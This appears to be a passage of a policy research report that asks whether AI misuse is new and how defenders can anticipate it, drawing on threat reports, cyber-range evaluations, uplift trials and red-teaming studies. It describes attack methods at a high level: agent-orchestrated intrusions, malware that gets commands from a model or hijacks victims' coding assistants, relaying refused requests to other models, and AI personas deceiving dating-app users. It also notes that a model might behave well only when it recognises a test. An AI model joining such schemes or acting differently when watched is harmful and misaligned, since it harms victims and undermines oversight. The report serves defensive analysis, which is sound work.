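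Suppose the company had banned 1,000 such accounts and could map 832 of them. The other 168 might be ordinary attackers who left few traces, or they might include methods that the catalogue lacks. Guru and colleagues do not report how many accounts they left out, or whether they set aside any actions because no entry fitted. Matching could also hide novelty, because an analyst who has to describe an action using existing entries will usually find one that is close enough. For example, orchestration was the most important feature of the most dangerous case, but it does not appear among the 13,873 observations.

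The study is better evidence for the more modest claim that many people who misuse AI for cyberattacks still use techniques defenders know, so indicators based on those techniques remain worth watching. It cannot show how rare the unmapped methods are, and it covers only cyberattacks.

### How quickly orchestration spread

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers a wider range of misuse, though the company chose cases that were notable and novel. By then, Anthropic had seen GTG-1002's methods among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, and anyone could download software that reproduced much of what GTG-1002 had built.

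In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The activist used stolen access keys, kept a list of 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them. Criminals suspected of links to the extortion group ShinyHunters took about three hours to go from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems.

The combination that was new in November 2025 was thus in fairly common use less than a year later. An investigator who added orchestration to the list after the first case would have graded the activist's campaign as a variant. Recognising GTG-1002 gave other defenders perhaps five months' warning before a lone activist worked the same way.

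Anthropic's September report weakens the argument from GTG-1002. In several of the most serious break-ins it describes, a person directed every step. Automation made attacks faster and cheaper, but it did not determine how much damage they did. Even in the most automated operations, people still chose the targets and reviewed the stolen material.

According to Anthropic, none of the cyber operations depended on a technique that was entirely new to defenders. Yet the activist broke into at least four websites through an undocumented flaw, and a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to find more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. These statements are consistent because breaking in through a software flaw is an old, catalogued technique, and each new flaw counts as a variant of it. However, a signature that matches attacks on one particular flaw would not match attacks on a new one.

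Signatures also stop being useful sooner if attackers automatically renew their tools once security products detect them, as one espionage group did.

Fraudsters have also combined existing methods in new ways. In April 2026 Anthropic found an app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as users' matches. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 real users, although the studio advertised its service as fully human. The studio mixed in hired workers, roughly one for every three AI personas, to make the video calls that Claude could not. Anthropic says the scheme used no new technique for misusing a model. A monitor that checked one conversation at a time would have found little, because the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play service and the deception was visible only from outside the conversation.

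### New categories on an old list

Some misuse that is new to AI developers is already familiar to others. Anthropic's September report lists conventional weapons development as a category of misuse identified since its previous report, in November 2025. It describes six cases, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

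Governments and United Nations panels have tracked weapons programmes like this for decades, usually by examining recovered hardware and public records. The harm was already on their lists, and only the help from an AI model was new. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. A developer can therefore anticipate some "new" misuse by consulting the lists of people who already track the same harms by other means.

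Criminals now steal access to AI. They sell the stolen accounts and keys, or use them to run their own attacks at the owner's expense. One Russian-speaking group that used to break into hotel booking systems attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, repeating one method that had worked. Credential theft is an old crime, but a fraud team that watched hotels would have had no reason to watch the companies that test and resell AI models.

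Covert distillation comes closest to a new kind of harm. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, and it is a standard method when the original model's owner agrees. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have distilled Claude without permission since February 2026, and it attributes the largest campaign, of more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, to Alibaba. OpenAI reports similar activity and, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week.

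The direct victim is the AI company, which has a commercial reason to object. The danger to the public comes later and is harder to observe. The copied model may have the original's abilities without its safeguards, so someone could use it for a cyberattack that the original's safeguards would have blocked. Whether this is a new kind of harm or large-scale theft of trade secrets depends on how broadly one defines such theft.

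### How the biology cases came to light

Anthropic's September report also describes five cases of biological research that could support the development of weapons. The company does not claim that the scientists meant any harm, so these cases may not strictly be misuse. They are mainly useful for showing which warning signs led to their detection and which did not.

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on altering a virus. The classifier had stopped every exchange about the application, but investigators looked further because the work was planned for a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. Its developers later set it up to send more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse.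 The classifier had no description of such a platform, and investigators discovered it by following up a request of a kind the classifier already recognised.

In two other cases, researchers redesigned toxins, mostly with stated medical aims. Their work largely passed the classifier, as Anthropic had intended. The classifier is meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons, and blocking all research on new toxins would also block a great deal of medical research. Anthropic's list of biological dangers gave it no grounds to act against these users, but it banned them for evading its restrictions on where customers may be.

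Anthropic does not explain how it found the remaining two cases. In one, a researcher planned bird flu experiments over several weeks using only the company's weakest models, because the classifiers on its stronger ones blocked such work.

Monitoring has been better at finding new methods of misuse than at stopping the people who use them. Anthropic closed the accounts of the covert platform's operator in May, but the operator was back within days and, within weeks, was developing the platform through new subscriptions under new identities. This later activity gave the investigators a clearer picture of what they had already found.

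### Faster attacks or new attacks?

Several companies hold that AI mostly speeds up old methods. Microsoft (2026), in a report on the year to June 2026, says AI has compressed the security cycle from days to minutes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft* quotes the company as saying of attackers' uses of AI during break-ins that "none of these represent new attack methods". Microsoft considers their scale and speed the immediate problem.

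Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026) reports that phishing was the way in for 23% of the intrusions that Microsoft's responders investigated, up from 7% a year earlier. The share that began with attacks on software exposed to the internet rose from 15% to 24%. Both methods are old. AI probably contributed to the increases, but the figures do not show how much.

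OpenAI has reached a similar view by looking at what people ask its models to do. In October 2025 it described a scam network, apparently in Cambodia, that used AI to make its existing work more efficient rather than to develop new methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers romance scams, covert influence operations and a fraud called "False Witness". Such schemes, which included fake legal services, follow long-standing tactics, according to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026). Exceptions include a tactic that OpenAI described in June 2026 as apparently new, in which invented personas encouraged a real influencer.

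One influence operation that OpenAI disrupted used a very old method, the front organisation. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* describes a supposed research centre in Latin America that Russians controlled through an invented woman called Mia Clark. The centre's local employees may not have known whom they worked for. OpenAI placed the operation in category 5 of 6 on a scale of how far such campaigns spread, higher than any it had disrupted before. Yet according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*, the operators used AI mainly to write internal reports. An operation can do a lot of harm without using a new method or relying much on AI.

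Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) makes the strongest case for novelty. It reported that attackers had gone beyond productivity gains and were using "novel AI-enabled malware" in real operations. Such malware can change its behaviour while it runs.

PROMPTSPY, Android malware described in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026), is a clear example of a new technique for a known harm. Its purpose, to spy on the phone's owner and resist removal, is familiar, but it sends a description of what is on the screen to one of Google's Gemini models and carries out the taps and swipes that the model returns. A signature can match the instructions contained in ordinary malware, but PROMPTSPY gets some of its instructions only when it needs them, and they can differ from phone to phone. The requests also create a new place to look for misuse,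 because the company that runs the model receives them.

Another piece of malware used the victims' own AI tools. Help Net Security reports that attackers hid it in tampered versions of a popular software package in August 2025. It looked for AI coding assistants on the infected computers and had them search for passwords and keys, exposing about 2,000 secrets from 225 victims. Intruders have long used whatever tools they found on a victim's machine, but a security team that knew this would still have had to realise that a coding assistant could now be one of those tools.

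The same May report from Google describes the first case in which its analysts believe criminals used AI to develop attack code for an unknown software flaw. The code had the tidy explanatory comments typical of a language model and cited an invented severity rating. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks that finding it early may have prevented this. The analysts do not believe the criminals used Gemini, so they had no conversations to examine and inferred the role of AI from the code alone. Such evidence partly compensates for the selection effect in Anthropic's data, because it can expose misuse that another company's monitoring missed.

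Google and Microsoft disagree less than their wording suggests, because Microsoft is judging methods of attack while Google is judging how the malware works inside. A familiar kind of attack can use malware that works in a new way, and that difference matters to the people defending against it. Google's analysts also report that they have seen no breakthrough in influence operations, and that attackers, like other users, mostly ask AI models for research and help with problems.

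An old method carried out faster can be as much of a problem for monitoring as a new one. If a bank needs a day to respond to a warning, an attack that takes three hours will succeed even if every step matches a known indicator.

### The cases by grade

The table grades nine of these cases against what defenders already knew.

| Case | Source | Already known | New | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romance scams and fake legal services | OpenAI | The deception and the theft | Help from ChatGPT | Variant |
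| False research centre in Latin America | Business Today | Front organisations and planted articles | AI for internal reports and some of the content | Variant |
| Attack code for an unknown flaw | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Breaking in through software flaws | The flaw itself, and AI's probable part in finding it | Variant |
| Rocket guidance software in Yemen | Anthropic | Weapons programmes of this kind | An AI model in place of engineers | Variant |
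| GTG-1002 | Guru and colleagues | All 30 techniques | An AI agent that links the steps | New combination |
| Dating apps with AI personas | Anthropic | Fake profiles and romance fraud | Thousands of AI personas mixed with hired people | New combination |
| PROMPTSPY | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Spying on phones | Malware that gets instructions from a model as it runs | New technique |
| Malware that used victims' AI assistants | Help Net Security | Theft of passwords and keys | The search carried out by the victim's own AI tool | New technique |
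| Covert distillation | Anthropic | Distillation, and theft of trade secrets | Mass copying of a model's abilities without its safeguards | Disputed, possibly a new kind of harm |

Some of these grades are debatable. For example, a reader who counts handing decisions to an AI agent as a technique in its own right would move GTG-1002 down a row or two. The number of cases in each grade also means little, because companies publish what they find interesting. If anything, this should make new methods look more common than they are among the cases companies catch, though the same reasoning doesn't apply to the cases they miss.

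The empty space at the bottom of the table should be interpreted with particular caution because companies organise their reports by type of harm, such as fraud, surveillance or influence operations. A case that fitted none of these headings would be reported only if someone noticed it, decided that it was harmful and created a heading for it. Anthropic created one for conventional weapons, but weapons are easy to recognise as dangerous.

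### What an early forecast got right

A fairer test of foresight compares events with a list written beforehand. The best-known early list is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, published in 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT. It describes how people might misuse AI technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years, and groups these misuses under digital, physical and political security.

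Much of what they described has since happened. They expected AI to personalise phishing messages, imitate voices, search for software flaws and run influence campaigns. They expected states to automate the surveillance of dissidents, and in 2026 Anthropic found a consultant using Claude to build a system for Mali's intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. They worried about swarms of armed drones, and one of Anthropic's weapons cases involves freelancers in Russia building software for such a swarm. They also foresaw that AI would let unskilled people do what had once required experts, and that outsiders might copy a company's model by sending it many queries.

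Their scenarios were less accurate about how AI products themselves would be misused. They did not describe a trade in stolen access to AI models, malware that gets its instructions from a commercial model, or an intruder who uses the victim's own AI assistant. All three depend on general-purpose AI being a service that millions of people use, which it was not in 2018. The forecasters predicted the harms better than the methods, perhaps because people's reasons for attacking each other change more slowly than their tools.

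A forecast can also name a harm correctly without anticipating the method. The forecast that AI would help find software flaws was accurate, but a developer in 2025 could not have used it to decide which accounts to investigate. Such forecasts were more useful for deciding where to build defences. A company that took the forecast of voice cloning seriously could have prepared years before fraudsters used cloned voices widely, without knowing the details of any particular call.

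A long list of broad possibilities is also bound to include some that come true. In one of the 2018 scenarios, a cleaning robot carrying a hidden bomb enters a government ministry, recognises the minister's face and explodes. Nothing like it appears in the threat reports of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft or OpenAI described above. A security team that had given every scenario equal attention would have spent part of its budget watching for this kind of attack.

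## Can tests of a model's capabilities give warning before misuse occurs?

The forecasters of 2018 were better at naming harms than at naming the methods attackers would use. Capability testing builds on that strength, because testers examine what a model can do without having to predict how an attacker will use it. If a model can take over a practice computer network without help, the people who defend real networks have reason to prepare, even if no attacker has tried it yet.

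In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should test their most advanced models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill in cyberattacks or weapons design, at every stage from training to use. The researchers came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so their proposal does not cover most fraud.

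A test of a model's capabilities needs no evidence about anyone's intentions. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to assume that someone will misuse the model, and to treat it as highly dangerous if it has all the abilities needed to cause extreme harm.

### From a threat model to a decision

A capability evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how. In one threat model, an attacker already has access to part of a company's network and wants control of all of it.

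Testers then turn the threat model into tasks. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023, built a practice network, known as a cyber range, called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first surveying the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

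The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Testers may switch off the model's safeguards, give it tools and let it work for a long time. Without this effort, a model may fail a test only because the testers prompted it poorly. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason in steps made it perform much better. Shevlane and colleagues also warn that a model might recognise a test and behave well only during it.

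The developer compares the test result with a threshold, a level of ability at which it has promised to act. The 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones.

If a model crosses a threshold, the developer might pause training, train a smaller model, restrict the release or better protect the model's files. Shevlane and colleagues also want developers to report worrying results to other companies, regulators and researchers, who would otherwise not receive the warning.

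### The list behind the tests

Capability testing also begins with a list, because a threat model describes a harm that someone has imagined. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities a model might have: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, planning over long periods, developing AI, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. They called the list incomplete and named "unknown threat models" as a limitation of the approach.

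But the entries are much broader than those in a catalogue of attack techniques, so they can cover new methods. One entry, planning over long periods, means carrying out many dependent steps and adapting when something goes wrong. The GTG-1002 campaign relied on this ability in 2025, and the ATT&CK catalogue had no entry for it. Testers who followed the 2023 list would have measured a relevant ability even if they had not described the attack.

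Other recent misuse would have been harder to anticipate this way. The studio that ran thousands of fake dating personas needed a model that could pass for a person. The 2023 list includes that ability under deception, but nearly every chatbot now has it, so a positive test result would not have given anyone reason to expect this scheme. Criminals who sell stolen access to AI models don't need the models to have any dangerous ability. Capability tests are therefore better suited to anticipating misuse that depends on a rare skill than misuse that applies a common skill on a large scale.

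### What the cyber tests showed in 2026

AISI's published results can be used to check how well capability tests have warned of cyberattacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. A task's length is AISI's estimate of how long it would take a human expert. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

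In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow in a year to about 45 minutes at the slower rate and about 94 minutes at the faster one. Two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

AISI doesn't know whether these two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend, partly because the test was too easy for them. The collection had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of words that models process. Without the limit, the models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a horizon.

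The practice networks are a more realistic test because the model has to connect many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the first complete takeover of one such network, The Last Ones, in April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit.

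A later version of Mythos Preview took over The Last Ones twice as often as the version AISI tested first. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the first version had failed to complete. A test result can therefore go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

AISI then built harder ranges. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security than The Last Ones. The table shows how often each model took over the whole practice network.

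| Model | Practice network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed attempts |
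| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is also a better test of whether a model can find new methods. The Last Ones contains a route that its builders planted, so a model succeeds by finding weaknesses that someone has already thought of. The builders of Zero Energy planted no route and gave the models only the goal of gaining administrator control of the research systems. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not observed this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

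Testers can thus discover that a model can devise an attack they had not thought of themselves. They still have to specify the harm, which in this case was the takeover of a network. In terms of the four grades of novelty, a test like Zero Energy can warn of new combinations and new techniques for a known harm, but not of a new kind of harm.

The result has several limitations. A mistake in the network's set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Automated defences were running, but no security team was watching or responding, and AISI had turned off some of Windows' built-in protections. The models' own safeguards were also off. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's adviser on cyber defence, cautioned that the test does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

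AISI was much better at measuring models' capabilities than at forecasting them. It spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, solved it. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress in 2026 was faster than AISI forecast, even though the institute kept raising its forecasts. Shevlane and colleagues had hoped that developers could test weaker models to predict what the next one could do, but warned that some abilities appear only in larger models. Defenders therefore can't count on much warning before a capability exists, and most of their lead time has to come after testers first find it.

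OpenAI's ratings of its models changed almost as fast as AISI's results. In February 2026, as a precaution, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cyber. On 1 September, it named GPT-6 Astra as its first at the Critical level. Under the 2025 definitions, a Critical rating is a warning of unprecedented attacks, but it does not describe any of them.

Defenders who waited for a model to complete The Last Ones by itself would have been too late for at least one real attack. Anthropic disclosed the GTG-1002 campaign in November 2025, about five months before any model completed the range. It measures what a model can do alone, but a human attacker can choose the target, correct mistakes and take over when the model gets stuck. Help Net Security notes that human guidance could also have improved the Zero Energy results, and that AISI did not measure how much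 the models could help a human attacker.

### From capability to uplift

A model can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, but making a biological weapon also requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill. A model that does well on written biology tests may therefore add little to what a novice can achieve. To measure this added ability, known as uplift, researchers have to compare people who use AI with people who don't.

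*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The tasks modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

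Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without it, so they overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help.

AI may still have helped the participants in the trial. So few people succeeded in either group that, if AI had doubled the odds of success, the researchers would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Other measures suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a later analysis and estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical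 task, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a disadvantage) to 2.62 times.

The participants' experience suggests why the models' good test scores did not lead to more success. Models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and a novice could not necessarily spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Watching someone do a procedure may teach manual skills better than reading a description.

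The trial ran from June to August 2025, and companies have since replaced the models it tested with far more capable ones. It also left out some of the difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst case. A team with more experience of AI, or with software built for the purpose, might have gained more from the same models.

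AISI found a larger effect when it measured planning. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The two findings are compatible, because a person can write a good plan and still fail to carry it out.

A capability test in biology therefore gives an earlier and less certain warning than one in cyber. A developer who added safeguards in 2025 because a model did well on virology questions may have acted before the model could help a novice much. That is a reasonable precaution when the possible harm is so large, but the developer cannot tell from the test score how long it will take for the help to become substantial.

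### How much time does a warning give?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, have consistently been less capable than closed models, which companies keep on their own services. AISI has measured how long open-weight models take to catch up. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, defenders might be able to use that time to prepare.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the release dates of models with similar ability. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On the practice networks it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI concluded that open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. Barry's analysis for the research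 group Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a gap of 6 to 7 months for the later GLM-5.3.

In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested another open model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to make downloadable by 27 July. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, the first model to take it over completely, on 7 April, so an open model did the same less than four months later.

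This comparison makes the gap look smaller than it was. Kimi K3 succeeded once, while the first version of Mythos Preview succeeded three times. Kimi K3 also averaged only 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, which suggests a gap of more than five months. The leading US models averaged 28.5 steps by then. Defenders' lead time therefore depends on whether they are worried about attacks that succeed occasionally or reliably.

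The same gap of 4 to 7 months suggests roughly when open models might match the abilities that Zero Energy revealed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so an equivalent open model would appear between January and April 2027. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports that AISI also thinks comparable abilities may reach open models in 2027. AISI published its result on 1 December, so an organisation that began to prepare then would have one to four months before such a model appeared. One that had responded to OpenAI's Critical rating on 1 September would have three more months.

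The estimate assumes that attackers wait for an open model, but some criminals already use stolen access keys to reach closed ones. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has observed a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers combine automated hacking tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. If someone stole the files of a leading closed model, the interval would disappear.

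Other obstacles could give defenders more time. AISI's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) explains that a real attacker would also have to get into the network and avoid or outpace any security team. But an open model is unlikely to slow the attacker down by refusing, since AISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro declined a few tasks and usually complied when asked again. Cost is not much of an obstacle either. A full attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

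The gap may also change. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the sudden improvement of April 2026. Covert distillation could shorten the gap by letting a company copy abilities instead of developing them. Defenders would have longer if the companies that release open models held back the most dangerous ones. AISI measured the gap only for cyber, so a government can't assume it has as many months to prepare for misuse in biology.

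For new methods of misuse, the weakest assumption is that someone tests for the right ability. Defenders' time to prepare begins when a closed model gains the ability, whether or not anyone notices. If no one tests for it, an open model may have the ability before defenders realise they should have been preparing.

### What defenders did with the interval

Anthropic tried to use the interval when it announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to the security company Airbus Protect (2026), Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of defensive partners, under an initiative called Project Glasswing. Epoch AI puts the size of the initiative at more than $100 million and says it was meant to secure the world's most critical software.

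This kind of preparation can work against methods that nobody has described. If a company finds and repairs a flaw in its software, attackers can't use that flaw, however inventive the rest of the attack is. The partners could use the model to search for such flaws before attackers had an equivalent one. Most fraud can't be fixed in a similar way, because it exploits a person's willingness to trust a familiar voice.

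The partners' head start was short. GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, appeared the same month. By July, according to CAISI, four closed models available to the public had completed The Last Ones. A company that restricts a model gains time only until a competitor releases a similar one, though the public versions of these models had safeguards.

Epoch AI also describes the sceptics' argument that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, since OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and no cyber catastrophe followed. That outcome is some evidence against an immediate disaster, but it does not show what would have happened without GPT-5.5's safeguards or the repairs that defenders had time to make. It also provides little evidence about the risk once open models catch up.

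Project Glasswing also relied on one company to decide whom to warn. O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, had proposed a permanent system for the United States, based loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. Anyone who discovered a dangerous capability, whether a developer, a government tester or an independent researcher, would report it to a central coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies that can respond, so they can prepare before the public learns of the capability.

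In one of their hypothetical examples, a developer finds a new cyberattack ability in a model before releasing it. The coordinator alerts the government, which works with developers to use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure. In another, improvements to a biological design tool make it noticeably better at designing pathogens, and the government tracks the progress while developing countermeasures.

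Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. A company that does not know what it has to report may report too much and overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little. A narrower definition would help but could leave out a capability nobody had foreseen. Reports from independent researchers could partly fill that gap, provided the coordinator accepts reports that fit none of its categories.

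The proposal called for Congress to appoint the coordinator and to strengthen reporting duties that had begun under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. But governments now carry out some of the proposed functions. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before it was due to be available for download. In the UK, AISI tests the models and the NCSC tells organisations how to respond.

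Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* lists the NCSC's advice after the Zero Energy result. The NCSC advised organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, fix flaws within hours instead of days, take old systems offline if nobody can repair or monitor them, and be able to isolate and recover a compromised system. Haigh acknowledged that none of this advice was new. Most of it is useful against unfamiliar attacks because it does not depend on knowing the attacker's method. However, an organisation that has put off this work for years may not finish it in four months.

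The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) asks developers to look for risks beyond those it lists. The code is voluntary, but companies can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models agree to assess four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. They also agree to consider what other large-scale risks their model could pose to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, drawing on what they know about the model and about incidents involving similar ones. Their evaluations must include some open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. These steps could reveal a risk that the code omits, but only if a developer's staff think of it or recognise it in a test.

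## Can red teams find misuse that is on no list?

Red-teaming can begin with a less specific target than a capability test, which measures an ability someone has already chosen. People or programs act as adversaries and search an AI system for harms or weaknesses before real adversaries find them. The US military used the term "red team" as early as the 1960s for people who modelled Soviet behaviour, and computer security later adopted it. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point.

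Most AI red teams look for harms that someone has already named. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, sorted 104 research papers by the type of risk the researchers set out to study. In 102 of them, the researchers named or implied the type in advance. The other two left the type open and argued that researchers may need to define the harms from scratch.

Three methods leave more room for surprises.

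| Method | What goes in | What happens | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts without a script | A model, and specialists in fields such as medicine or national security | The specialists use the model for months and follow up anything odd | Descriptions of harmful behaviour |
| Models that invent tasks | One model to set tasks and one to attempt them | Thousands of rounds of inventing, attempting and scoring | An archive of abilities and failures, grouped by subject |
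| Scenario exercises | People who know crime, policing or crisis management | They discuss what offenders might do, or act out a response | A ranking of possible crimes, or a list of gaps in the response |

### Experts without a script

Feffer and colleagues compared public accounts of six red-teaming exercises. Five tested models from Anthropic, DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the sixth was the DEF CON event. Some teams were made up of paid crowdworkers or conference visitors, who had about 30 to 50 minutes per task. Specialists had far fewer limits on their time and sometimes received versions of the model without safeguards. Two exercises lasted six or seven months before the model's release.

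Time limits affected what the teams found. Some testers kept returning to one type of harm because it was easy to produce, so harms that were harder to produce may have gone untested. One exercise produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks, but if many of them pursue the same easy harm, the total is a poor measure of the range of harms the team tested.

In all six exercises, the red team found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. This supports the case for unscripted exploration. However, a benchmark can miss a harm that any police officer would recognise, and only three of the exercises led to published examples, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a finding was previously unknown or just missing from the tests.

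Broad instructions avoid steering testers towards harms the organisers already expect, but they can also produce findings with little relevance to real use. Feffer and colleagues suggest giving a large crowd open instructions and plenty of time, supported by specialists who can judge what the crowd finds. None of the six exercises tried this combination.

What a red team finds also depends on which specialists it includes. An expert on biological weapons might use a model for months without considering how a fraudster could deceive an AI agent that pays household bills. Gipiškis and colleagues recommend combining experienced specialists, who can relate a new situation to past incidents, with checklists of known risks, because safety engineers assume that people will overlook things. Experience of past incidents should help most with new combinations of known techniques, and less with new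 kinds of harm, because there are no past incidents to compare them with.

### Models that invent their own tests

*Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025) uses one language model, the "scientist", to explore another, the "subject", by inventing tasks for it. The same model can fill both roles.

The scientist starts with an archive of trivial tasks, such as repeating a greeting. In each round it reads a random sample from the archive and proposes a new type of task, with instructions and a way of scoring the answer. The software finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposal unless it is "interestingly new" by comparison. The subject then attempts the task several times. The archive records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness.

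With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, for about 10 cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic puzzle that the researchers could not find online, but it got a sequence of three arithmetic operations wrong, and nobody had asked the scientist to test either.

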